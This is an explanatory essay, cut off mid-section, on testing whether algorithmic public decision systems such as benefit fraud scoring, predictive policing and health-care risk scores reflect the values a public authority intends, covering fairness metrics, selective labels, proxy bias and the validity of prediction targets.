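# Verifying that automated public decision systems match the values a public authority intends

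## What does it mean for a public decision system to match intended values?

An automated public decision system is software that makes, or strongly shapes, a public body's decisions about people. Tax offices use such systems to choose which benefit claims to investigate, child welfare agencies to decide which reports warrant a visit, and cities to rank homeless people for housing. In many American courts, a judge sees a computed risk score before deciding whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. Over 60% of the US population lived in jurisdictions with such tools, according to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

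Many of these systems learn from past cases, which reflect the prejudice and errors of the people who decided them. Authorities and their suppliers therefore attempt debiasing, changing a system's data, training or cut-offs to reduce differences between groups. The authority then wants to know whether the system's decisions match the public values it intends. A public value is an aim, such as equal treatment or help for the neediest, that a legitimate public authority has adopted for a decision. This match is harder to confirm than the accuracy of the software's predictions, because many people interpret and apply a value before it affects anyone, and often nobody has written it down precisely enough to settle difficult cases.

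### From past cases to a decision

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, separate hand-coded systems, whose rules programmers write, from systems that derive their rules from data. Hand-coded rules can discriminate too. Their example is a rule that refuses benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months without a break, which may exclude women on maternity leave. A lawyer can read that rule and object to it, but sometimes no one can easily read a rule that a system derived from data.

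A benefits office might want to find applications that contain serious errors. It has files on several thousand applications that its staff investigated in earlier years. Each file holds features, which are recorded facts such as income, household size or number of recent moves, and a label, which is the recorded answer for that case, here whether the investigator found an error. Developers run a statistical procedure over the files to find combinations of features that tended to go with errors. The quantity they train the system to predict is its target.

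The resulting model computes a risk score for each new application, say between 0 and 1. The office sets a cut-off, perhaps 0.7, and the software flags every application that scores higher. The budget often determines the cut-off. If staff have time for 25 investigations, the office sets it just below the 25th-highest score. An official then opens each flagged file and decides whether to investigate, hold back the payment or let the application through.

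Bias can enter this process in several ways. A feature may be a proxy for something the office does not record or may not use, as postcode can be for ethnicity. The labels are also incomplete, because the office knows the answer only for people whom somebody chose to investigate. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed.

### One hundred applicants

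Suppose 100 people apply and 20 of the applications contain a serious error. The system flags 25 applications. Of those, 15 contain an error and 10 do not.

| | Serious error | In order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 true positives | 10 false positives | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 false negatives | 70 true negatives | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

This kind of table is called a confusion matrix. "Positive" means only that the system raised a flag, which is usually bad for the applicant. The base rate is the share of the group that has the predicted condition, here 20 ÷ 100, or 20%. The flag rate is 25 ÷ 100, or 25%.

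The ten people wrongly flagged can appear in an official report as three different percentages, depending on the denominator:

- The false positive share divides them by everyone in the group: 10 ÷ 100 = 10%.
- The false positive rate divides them by those who should not have a flag: 10 ÷ 80 = 12.5%.
- The false discovery rate divides them by everyone flagged: 10 ÷ 25 = 40%.

An applicant with a correct form will care about the 12.5% chance of being flagged anyway, while a caseworker who opens a flagged file faces a 40% chance that the form is correct. Overall accuracy, the figure suppliers like to quote, is (15 + 70) ÷ 100, or 85%. That is only five percentage points better than a system that flags no one, which would be right about 80 of the 100 applicants and find none of the errors.

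To compare men and women, for example, an analyst fills in one such table for each group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the standard names for two kinds of equality. Statistical parity requires equal flag rates. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of real errors that the system catches (15 ÷ 20, or 75%, in the example). When base rates differ between groups, a system that treats them equally on one measure usually treats them unequally on another.

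A real office cannot complete the table because nobody examines the 75 unflagged applications. The five errors among them stay hidden, so the office cannot know the true base rate. It also cannot calculate the false positive rate, whose denominator includes every correct application that the system did not flag. The office can still calculate the false positive share and the false discovery rate if it investigates everyone it flags and the investigators get the answer right. An office's choice of fairness measure therefore sometimes depends as much on what it can count as on what it cares about.

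### From a value to its effect

A value affects a person through a chain: value, policy goal, target, measure, model, decision, consequence. The Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG) summarises a framework with a shorter chain, in which officials identify values and build them into policies and services, and people then experience benefit or harm. Learned systems add links in the middle, and the match can fail at any of them. For example, a city council might want its housing support to go to the neediest people.

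Officials first turn the value into a policy goal, in this case "prevent evictions". That goal already excludes a family sleeping on a relative's floor, because the family has no tenancy to lose.

The developers then need a target that exists in the records, so they choose court eviction orders. Tenants who move out after a threat from the landlord never reach a court, so the system treats them as successes. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) describes the same mismatch in criminal justice, where developers want to predict crime but train on re-arrests, which depend partly on whom the police arrest.

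The council next chooses a measure by which to judge the system. If it picks overall accuracy, and three households in a hundred receive an eviction order, a system that predicts no evictions scores 97%. A more sensible measure would be the share of evicted households that the system had placed near the top of its list. Even then, if most of the old files come from the city centre, the system can rank households well there and badly in the outer districts while the city-wide average looks fine.

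A good ranking does not fully determine who gets help. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two rules for turning categories of need into allocations. Under hierarchical prioritization, an agency serves everyone in the top category, then moves to the next, until the budget runs out. Under weighted prioritization, each category receives a fixed share of the budget. Suppose the council has 40 places for 100 households, of which 20 are at high risk, 30 at medium and 50 at low. The hierarchical rule serves all 20 high-risk households and gives the remaining 20 places to the medium group, so each medium-risk household has a 67% chance of a place. Low-risk households get nothing. With weighted shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, the three groups get 16, 12 and 12 places, which gives each household an 80%, 40% or 24% chance, respectively.

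If the budget is halved to 20 places, the weighted rule halves everyone's chances, while the hierarchical rule still serves every high-risk household and leaves the medium group with no chance. Moon and Guha show that under hierarchical prioritization the ratio between two groups' chances of help can grow without limit as resources shrink, even if nobody discriminates within a category. The scores are identical in all four calculations, so no test of the model would reveal the choice about fairness that separates the two rules.

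Caseworkers also influence the decision. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot (a limited use of a system on live cases with real consequences) in which caseworkers received suggestions about the best job programme for each client and largely ignored them. Staff who reject the goals behind a tool may well ignore its suggestions too.

A sound decision can also have no effect. For example, the right household may get a visit, but the visitor brings a leaflet on budgeting when the household needs a month's rent. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout, which suggested that the system had little or no effect on student outcomes.

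Repairs late in the chain do little to fix faults near its beginning. Even if a developer equalised error rates between districts, the housing system would still overlook the family sleeping on a relative's floor. Coston and colleagues argue that if the target is wrong, later efforts to align a model with human values may even backfire.

### Three questions about a match

Someone who declares that a system matches its values may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

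1. Does the system meet the chosen measure in a test?
2. Does it still meet the measure on live cases?
3. Does the measure express the value that the authority meant?

The first is a matter of calculation. The benefits office sets aside some old labelled files, runs the model on them and compares, for example, the false discovery rates for men and women. Small groups make the result uncertain, and the labels may be wrong, but the office and its critics can at least agree on how to do the calculation.

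The second requires observation, because live cases differ from old files. People move, laws change, and the old files were never a fair sample. Coston and colleagues report that, in lending, disparities calculated among applicants whose loans the bank had approved notably understated the disparities among all applicants. A system that passes today can also fail after a change in policy or population, even if its code stays the same.

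More data alone will not answer the third question. Suppose the benefits office equalises false discovery rates between men and women, both in the test and in practice, but the council meant "equal treatment" to mean that poor districts should face no more scrutiny than rich ones. Every figure in the report would be correct, but the system would not provide the equal treatment the council intended. Somebody has to argue, based on the council's purposes, that a measure is the right one, and others may reasonably disagree.

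Social scientists already had names for much of this, and Coston and colleagues apply them to predictive algorithms. Internal validity is how far a claim holds in the setting of the study, and external validity is how far it holds outside that setting. Construct validity concerns whether a measure captures what the researcher set out to measure. Coston and colleagues treat validity as a precondition for judging fairness. This seems right, because equal error rates in predicting re-arrest are poor evidence of equal treatment if arrests themselves are unequal.

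A fairness audit is a structured check, against stated criteria, of how a system treats different groups. Liu and colleagues define the evaluation of such systems as quantifying the gap between articulated expectations and measured behaviour, so someone must state the expectations before an evaluator can measure the gap.

### Whose intention counts

Scholars of public administration have tried for decades to define public values. In *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, Schiff, Schiff and Pierson (2021) use the political scientist Barry Bozeman's definition, which says that public values provide normative consensus about "the principles on which governments and policies should be based". The singular, "public value", usually refers to the benefit or harm that people actually experience. Rystrøm and colleagues use five public values: participation,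 procedural justice, human rights, quality of governance and responsibility. For software, they interpret these as transparency, explainability, non-discrimination, the state's capacity to run the system, and accountability.

The consensus weakens when people have to apply it. *Public values* (Bozeman, 2019), a study of more than 2,000 US citizens, found that respondents widely agreed on a handful of values but answered inconsistently when those values came up in concrete scenarios. Schiff and colleagues gave 1,460 American adults short descriptions of government systems in child welfare and criminal justice. Respondents rated government about a third of a standard deviation lower when the system described was biased. This is good evidence that the public wants fairness, but it doesn't help an agency choose between equal flag rates and equal false positive rates.

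Intended values can also conflict with each other. De Graaf (2025), in *Value-Based Governance*, points to a tension in every benefit scheme between paying entitled people efficiently and preventing fraud. A legislature can write both aims into a statute without saying how many honest applicants the agency may delay for each bad claim it stops. In the group of 100 above, the system wrongly flags ten people to find 15 errors. A lower cut-off would find more errors but also wrongly flag more honest people. The ministry may want savings, the agency a manageable workload, and the caseworkers some leeway for a family that filled in a form badly, and each can cite the statute in support.

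If none of them chooses, whoever builds the system does. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) draws on an ethnographic study of data scientists by Passi and Barocas, who found that selecting a target involved judgement and negotiation. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, warn that private engineers' detailed design decisions can settle policy questions. They want choices between competing values to be made through democratic processes.

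Elected politicians can be clear about the values they choose and still choose badly. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2013 and 2019. According to de Graaf, officials saw signs that the policy was too harsh but kept to fraud prevention because they believed it was their elected superiors' mandate. Software that served that intention would have matched what the politicians were asking for at the time, but it would have undermined fairness and lawfulness, which the state also professed.

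Paper procedures also usually lacked a clear statement of intent that developers could copy. Liu and colleagues describe research by Johnson and Zhang on the priority categories that housing authorities use to allocate rent vouchers. The categories reflected a loose mix of aims: old distinctions about the "deserving poor", ties to the local community, and health needs. Developers who replace such a list with a risk score have to pick a target, and in doing so they rank aims that the housing authority had not ranked.

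## Why does bias in past records pass into a learned system?

Training adjusts a model until its scores fit the labels in the office's files as closely as possible. The best-fitting score for any combination of features is roughly the average label of the people on file who have it. If 30 of 100 files on self-employed applicants under 25 carry the label "error", the next such applicant will score about 0.3, even if the investigators got 10 of those 30 cases wrong.

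Past records are the only information the procedure has about who really made an error. If officials were harder on one group, a model that predicts their decisions very well has also learned their harshness. Testing usually fails to reveal this because the same officials decided the test files, so 95% accuracy means that the model agrees with them 95% of the time. How the bias enters the system, and even which group it hurts, depends on how the records were produced.

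### Labels that are wrong more often for one group

Label bias occurs when recorded answers are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, give the example of a university that wants to admit students by ability but can only observe their grades. If discrimination gives women lower grades than equally able men, a model that learns from grades will underrate women. Their formal definition of label bias assumes that ability has the same distribution in every group. An office that studies benefit errors or crime usually can't make the same assumption about them, so a difference between groups in its labels may reflect a real difference, bias, or both.

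Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how biased labels affect trained models. In seven public datasets, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, then trained ordinary models on the result and tested them on unaltered data. In one dataset, drawn from a census, the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. With the original labels, the true positive rate was 8 percentage points lower for women than for men. Flipping the labels of 20% of the high-earning women in the training data widened the gap to 21 points, and flipping all of them widened it to 55. In a set of chest X-rays, flipping the same proportions widened the gap between men and women from 1 point to 9 and then 48.

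Removing the disadvantaged group entirely from the training data did much less harm in most of the datasets. This matters because people often respond to a biased system by collecting more data on the group it serves badly. With 20% of the labels flipped, the gap was slightly smaller in six of eight comparisons when the training data left the group out, though most of those differences were within the noise.

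In public records, label bias often comes from the way people reach a service. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that predicts who will become homeless in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The model's label is use of homelessness services over 12 months, so someone who sleeps in a car or on a friend's sofa counts as housed. The developers expect the damage to be limited because most homeless people in the county go to a shelter at some point, particularly in winter, and any 12-month period includes a winter. In a warm city the same label would miss many more people, and an analyst could not detect the difference from the records alone.

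### Answers that exist only for some people

Some outcomes are missing from past records altogether. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, no one learns whether that defendant would have come to court. Liu and colleagues explain that past bail records therefore lack some of the outcomes developers want to predict. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same problem in child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear only for families the agency chose to investigate. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in hiring, policing, medical testing and financial auditing.

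The part of the records labelled with the true answer can be tiny. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education checked whether students who received a grant for living away from their parents actually lived away from them. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) covers 298,882 students from two of those years. The agency knew the true answer for 3,179 of them, about 1%.

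Standard statistical corrections for an unrepresentative sample mostly give extra weight to the kinds of people it has too few of. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that these corrections often fail with selective labels, even if the file contains everything the decision-maker knew. For example, if an office has never investigated a pensioner, it has no pensioners on file to give extra weight to.

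Suppose a benefits office has two groups of 1,000 applicants, A and B, and 100 applications in each group actually contain an error. Officials distrust group B, so they investigate 200 people in B and only 100 in A. They find 70 errors in B and 50 in A. Developers who know only each person's group could train a system on these records in three ways.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the decision to investigate | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% |
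| Predict an error among those investigated | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% | 70 ÷ 200 = 35% |
| Predict an error, counting everyone else as clean | 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5% | 70 ÷ 1,000 = 7% |
| Truth | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |

If the office had money for 300 investigations and used them on the cases with the highest scores, all 300 would go to group B under the first and third systems, and to group A under the second. All three systems use the same records, and each describes those records correctly.

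The 35% is low because officials tend to open the most suspicious files first. The first 100 files they opened in B probably contained about 50 errors, as in A, and the second 100 only about 20. Their extra distrust of B led them to open more files, which lowered their success rate, and the second system incorrectly treats the lower rate as a sign of honesty.

### When bias reverses and when it carries over

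Many people assume that a system trained on prejudiced decisions must come out prejudiced, a belief known by the phrase "bias in, bias out". Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, examined it with a mathematical model in which a police officer decides whether to search a pedestrian for contraband. Four variables describe each pedestrian:

- Y is 1 if the person carries contraband and 0 otherwise.
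- R is 1 if the person is Black and 0 if the person is white.
- X stands for facts that go on record, such as age, place and time.
- U stands for what the officer notices but does not record, such as nervous behaviour.

A find is worth 1 to the officer, and every search costs c. A prejudiced officer also gets a private bonus, τ (tau), from searching a Black pedestrian, which economists call taste-based discrimination. The officer therefore searches whenever

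E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR.

The left-hand side is the probability of contraband given everything the officer knows. With c = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, the officer searches white pedestrians when this probability is at least 30% and Black pedestrians when it is at least 20%. A data scientist then receives X, R and the result of each search, but doesn't see U or learn whether the unsearched people had contraband.

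The first theorem concerns a system that predicts Y among the people the officer searched. As τ rises, the predicted risk for Black pedestrians with given recorded features falls or stays the same, while the prediction for white pedestrians does not change. More prejudice in the records therefore makes the system more lenient towards the group that suffers the prejudice, an effect Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal.

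Among people with the same X and R, let μ be the average probability of carrying contraband, and let U* be the amount by which the officer's unrecorded impressions raise or lower that probability for a particular person. The officer searches if μ + U* ≥ c − τR, or equivalently if U* ≥ c − τR − μ. The system learns μ plus the average of U* among people above that threshold. Because those people looked more suspicious than average, its prediction is too high for the general population. A larger τ lowers the threshold for Black pedestrians, so people who look less suspicious enter the records and the average of U* among those searched drops. If τ is at least as large as c, the officer searches every Black pedestrian, so the average of U* is zero and the prediction for Black pedestrians is exactly right.

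The other two theorems reach the opposite result. If the system predicts the officer's decision to search, a lower bar means more searches, so the predicted value for Black pedestrians rises with τ or stays the same. If the system predicts "searched and carrying contraband" across the whole population, it treats everyone unsearched as not carrying any. More searches find more contraband in total, so this prediction rises too. Rambachan and Roth call both results bias inheritance. In the first theorem, prejudice affects only who is in the sample, whereas in these two it affects the label itself. Both kinds of label are used in other fields. Developers of hiring software commonly train on past hiring decisions, and some medical models treat an untested patient as healthy.

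A system can learn to favor the group that past decisions were prejudiced against, even when the prejudice did not produce more records on that group. A hiring manager who sets a higher bar for Black applicants hires fewer of them, but those few are unusually good in ways their files don't show. A system trained on employees' performance will then overrate Black applicants and recommend more of them.

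Rambachan and Roth also tried all three targets on records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which include more than 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the unrecorded information and selectively deleted searches to imitate officers with different degrees of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice grew, the first kind of system placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while the other two placed more there.

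The first theorem compares a system trained on more prejudiced searches with one trained on less prejudiced searches, and it doesn't establish that either is fair. It also depends on several assumptions. Officers must have useful information that isn't recorded, since otherwise a lower search threshold would not change the average outcome among people with the same recorded features. The prejudice must work by shifting that threshold; stereotypes, or noisier judgements about one group, might give other results. The proofs deal with the best possible predictor and don't account for errors from limited data. The baseline model also assumes that the system may use race. If it may not, the results still hold when other features reveal race completely, but when they reveal it only partly, the gap between the groups can change in either direction.

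The assumption most likely to fail in a public office is that outcome labels are unbiased. Rambachan and Roth assume that officers do not fabricate evidence against Black pedestrians or ignore evidence against white ones. A benefits investigator could bias the labels in milder ways, such as by recording a missing document as an error in group B but as an oversight in group A. If investigators wrongly marked 40 correct files in B as errors, the second system's data would show 110 errors in 200 investigations, or 55%, against 50% in A, and the reversal would disappear. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) reports a similar pattern in experiments on fraud data, where wrong labels harmed the disadvantaged group if they further raised its recorded fraud rate and helped it if they lowered that rate.

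### Why deleting the protected feature is not enough

An office that discovers such a pattern may delete ethnicity or gender from the data and retrain the system. Suppose the labels are biased against an ethnic group, and most of that group lives in three postcodes. Those postcodes are then correlated with unfavourable labels. While the system can use ethnicity, the postcodes may add little to its predictions. Once ethnicity is removed, training gives the postcodes more weight because doing so improves the fit to the labels.

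Ceccon and colleagues measured how much the remaining features reveal by training a second model to guess the protected feature from the others. They calculated how often this model ranked a random member of the group above a random non-member. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the ranking was always right. The value was 0.93 for gender in the census data and above 0.99 in the X-rays, the two datasets where flipped labels did so much damage. In two other datasets, on reoffending and employment, it was below 0.7, and even flipping all of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels made no statistically significant difference to the gap.

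None of these models used the protected feature as an input. When the proxies for it are weak, a model can't separate the group with the bad labels from the other group, so the bad labels distort its predictions for both. As Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies from the census data one at a time, the flipped labels widened the gap less and less.

The Dutch student checks show that a few features are enough to carry bias into a risk score. The agency's score used three: type of education, age, and distance between the student's address and the parents'. It did not use migration background. Holstege and colleagues used a clustering program to group the 2014 students by these features and by how often the agency rated them high risk. In the worst-affected cluster, the agency rated 50% of students high risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European migration background. In the least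 affected cluster, the figures were 3% and 10%. In 2024 the minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

People wrote the rules of that system by hand, yet the discrimination went unnoticed for over ten years. A learned system with hundreds of features can find such combinations without anyone choosing them. Proxies can also be informative. How close a student lives to their parents plausibly helps predict whether the student really moved out, and with so few labels it is hard to tell how much of the difference in scores reflected misuse of the grant.

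The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. Using about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, they found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. An important part of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-income workers.

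To avoid the problem of selective labels, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of taxpayers whom the IRS had picked at random. Black claimants did overclaim credits at higher rates, but not by enough to explain the gap in audit rates. The researchers suspect that features used as proxies for child custody or parenthood predict less well for Black families. They call the evidence suggestive because the IRS keeps its selection model confidential. Much of the gap also came from the IRS's choice of which kind of underpayment to look for, rather than from its records.

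### When the system makes its own records

After a system has been running for a year, its records are partly a result of its own flags. The flags determine whom officials investigate, the investigations produce labels, and the office retrains the system on those labels.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this loop with an urn model from probability theory. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in one area and black balls for those in another. Every morning somebody draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the only patrol to the area of that colour. If the patrol comes across a crime, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

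If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols each area receives is random, with odds that depend only on the number of balls of each colour in the urn at the start, so the system never learns that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, then with probability 1 practically every patrol eventually goes to the area with the higher rate. Both results hold even though patrols in the model are unprejudiced and discover crime at its true rate.

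Ensign and colleagues then ran their urn model on data from Oakland, California, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for a 2016 simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing system. Police had recorded 609 drug incidents in one neighbourhood and 379 in another. Estimates of actual drug use suggested that the first should get 56.7% of patrols, but in the urn model its share rose to 100%. Crimes that residents report enter the records regardless of where police patrol, so they weaken the feedback loop. However, the model still settled on the wrong share when it gave equal weight to residents' reports and crimes discovered by police. Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol itself, and its results fluctuated widely from run to run and did not settle on the right share either.

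Residents' reports are also biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation for Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only victims' reports. The simulation predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims seldom go to the police, regardless of how much crime those districts had.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, using records of real crimes. The software received data only on crimes that the simulated patrols discovered and, in half of the set-ups, on a further 40% that residents reported. Under PredPol, patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight set-ups. The older "hot spots" method, which sends officers wherever recent crimes cluster, had similar problems, and PredPol was fairer on average in most set-ups.

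Patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only aggravated assaults, but towards White ones in most set-ups when it used all recorded crimes. This is a reason not to assume the racial direction of the drift in advance. However, the simulation treats recorded crime as all crime and applies one reporting rate to the whole city, so it can't reveal any bias already in the records.

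There is less evidence from real deployments. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, which Semsar and colleagues summarise, an algorithm chose the patrol areas on some days and human analysts chose them on others. The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. The trial could show only that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts, and it did not examine where patrols end up after long use.

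In fraud detection, nobody verifies the transactions that the system flags, whereas those it lets through eventually turn out to be honest or fraudulent. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) reports experiments that imitated this, in which the first round of labels was accurate, later rounds contained more and more guesses, and unfairness grew. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, show mathematically that naive solutions do not guarantee fairness over repeated rounds of such decisions.

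### What an office must know about its records

The example of groups A and B gave the true number of errors. A real office would have only 120 findings from 300 investigations, and would know nothing about the other 1,700 people. Those records fit any true error rate from 5% to 95% in group A, and from 7% to 87% in group B. Without further assumptions, nobody can tell from them which group makes more errors, or which of the three systems is unfair to whom. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) formally analyses what can still be learned about accuracy and fairness when many labels are missing. Statistical parity avoids the problem because it compares only the decisions, which is partly why Holstege and colleagues used it for the Dutch students.

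An office first needs to know what the label records. It may be an official's decision, the finding of an investigation, or a set of findings with the missing ones filled in as "no error", and in the example this choice alone decides which group the system favours. The office also needs to know how people got into the records, including whether officials applied the same threshold to both groups and what they noticed but didn't write down. Even then, Rambachan and Roth's reversal holds only if investigators judged what they found by the same standard in each group. The office must also know how well the other features in the data reveal a person's group, and whether an earlier system chose the cases. Ensign and colleagues propose repairing the policing loop by discarding some of the discoveries from heavily patrolled areas, but this works only if somebody knows how likely a patrol was to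 go to each area.

Most of this is in old staff instructions, budget decisions and the investigators' memories, and little of it is in the dataset. Investigating a random sample of applicants, as the IRS does, would replace several of these guesses with measurements, provided the investigators treat a missing document the same way in both groups.

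## How is a public value turned into something that can be tested?

Before an authority can test a system against a value, somebody has to choose first a target for the system to predict, and then a measure for comparing how it treats different groups. A bad target is hard to notice afterwards, because a system can still predict it accurately. The best-documented case of a bad target comes from American health care.

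### Cost in place of need

US hospitals and insurers run care management programmes for people with complicated illnesses. Patients in these programmes get extra appointments and dedicated nurses, which is expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can observe future benefit, so the hospitals assume that patients with the greatest need will benefit most. The records don't measure need either, but insurance claims do include costs, and sick people's care generally costs more, so developers train the software to predict what a patient's care will cost next year.

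Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a typical commercial system of this kind, similar to those used by government agencies, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it would have passed a test against its own target, cost. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995.

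The result was very different when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' health. The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients, so a score that accurately predicted cost underestimated Black patients' need. The researchers suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including transport problems, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

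Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many Black patients the programme was missing. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the borderline patients in both groups were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes that rise to a change of target, but it came from the simulated replacement, and actually changing the target produced a smaller rise. To test such a change, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new systems on the hospital's data, each with a different target, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

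| Target | Black share of top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The simulation gave a much higher figure than 26.7% partly because it used patients' actual health in the year in question, which cannot be known in advance.

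A developer who compared only predictive performance would have seen fairly little difference between the three systems, yet the Black share of the top group was nearly twice as high in one as in another. The table also gives a reason to keep cost as the target, since a programme meant to save money might prefer the patients who account for 16.5% of spending to those who account for 12.1%. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for a programme with that aim. Somebody has to decide what the programme is for before a data scientist can say which target is right. The IRS made a similar choice when it decided which underpayments to look for.

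Human review corrected little of the bias. Doctors made the final decisions about many patients, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random from the same score bands would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then trained the system on an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, with no change to the statistical method. The new target may still understate need, since a chronic condition usually enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it.

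*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a tool that compares possible targets to find the least biased. In a test on the same health-cost problem, it needed a sample of only 1,024 patients. It can help an authority choose between targets already in the records, but somebody still has to think of those targets and collect the data.

### Does the measure capture the idea?

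The gap between cost and need is a problem of construct validity, the construct here being need. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, divide construct validity into seven aspects, most of which they apply to the health-care case:

- **Face validity:** whether the measurements look plausible. Cost passes, because sick people usually do cost more.
- **Content validity:** whether the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. Cost fails, because it reflects access to care as well as illness.
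- **Convergent validity:** whether the measure agrees with established measures of the same construct. This can mislead if they share a fault. Software that predicts crime from arrests will agree with other software that does so.
- **Discriminant validity:** whether the measure also picks up something it should not. Only 18% of the patients whom the health-care system selected were Black, although racial differences in health would suggest a higher share.
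- **Predictive validity:** whether the measure predicts related facts that did not go into it. Black and White patients with the same predicted cost differed in health.
- **Hypothesis validity:** whether the measure supports what researchers have good reason to believe about the construct. If income stands for social status, for example, it should go with better health, and healthy students with rich parents and low incomes are a sign that it leaves something out.
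- **Consequential validity:** what happens when people act on the measurements. Sick Black patients lost places to healthier White ones.

Jacobs and Wallach also ask whether a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. Britain's Universal Credit benefit measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived in a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 a month could receive one payment on 30 March and the next on 29 April. If both fell in the same window, the system recorded an income of £2,000 and cut the benefit. The developers could have found this fault by moving the start of the window and checking whether the recorded income changed.

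It is debatable whether such checks would have stopped the health-care system. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check, since it is well measured and reliably tracks the use of care. That seems right if the check measures only how well the system predicts costs. The checks for discriminant and predictive validity would have found the problem, but they need data on patients' health, separated by race. Outside researchers seldom get such data for a commercial system, and Obermeyer and colleagues describe their own access as rare.

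Construct validity is a matter of degree, and consequential validity is partly a moral question. Measures can also change the idea they are meant to capture. Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi studied SISFOH, which Peru uses to classify households by poverty and decide who can receive welfare. According to *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, a summary from the London School of Economics, they argue that such systems can reshape how a government defines a social problem and who it thinks deserves support. If they are right, testing the system against the government's current idea of poverty may be partly circular.

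### Four measures and the values behind them

Once an authority has a target, it needs a measure of fairness. The four measures below all compare groups, and each is based on a different idea of equal treatment.

Under equal flag rates, or statistical parity, the system flags the same share of each group for scrutiny, whatever its members have done. This suits an authority that regards scrutiny itself as a burden or insult that groups should bear equally. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that the law may require such parity in hiring or admissions, but finds it hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

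With an equal false positive share, each group as a whole bears the same burden of needless investigations. For example, if 10% of all women are investigated needlessly, so are 10% of all men.

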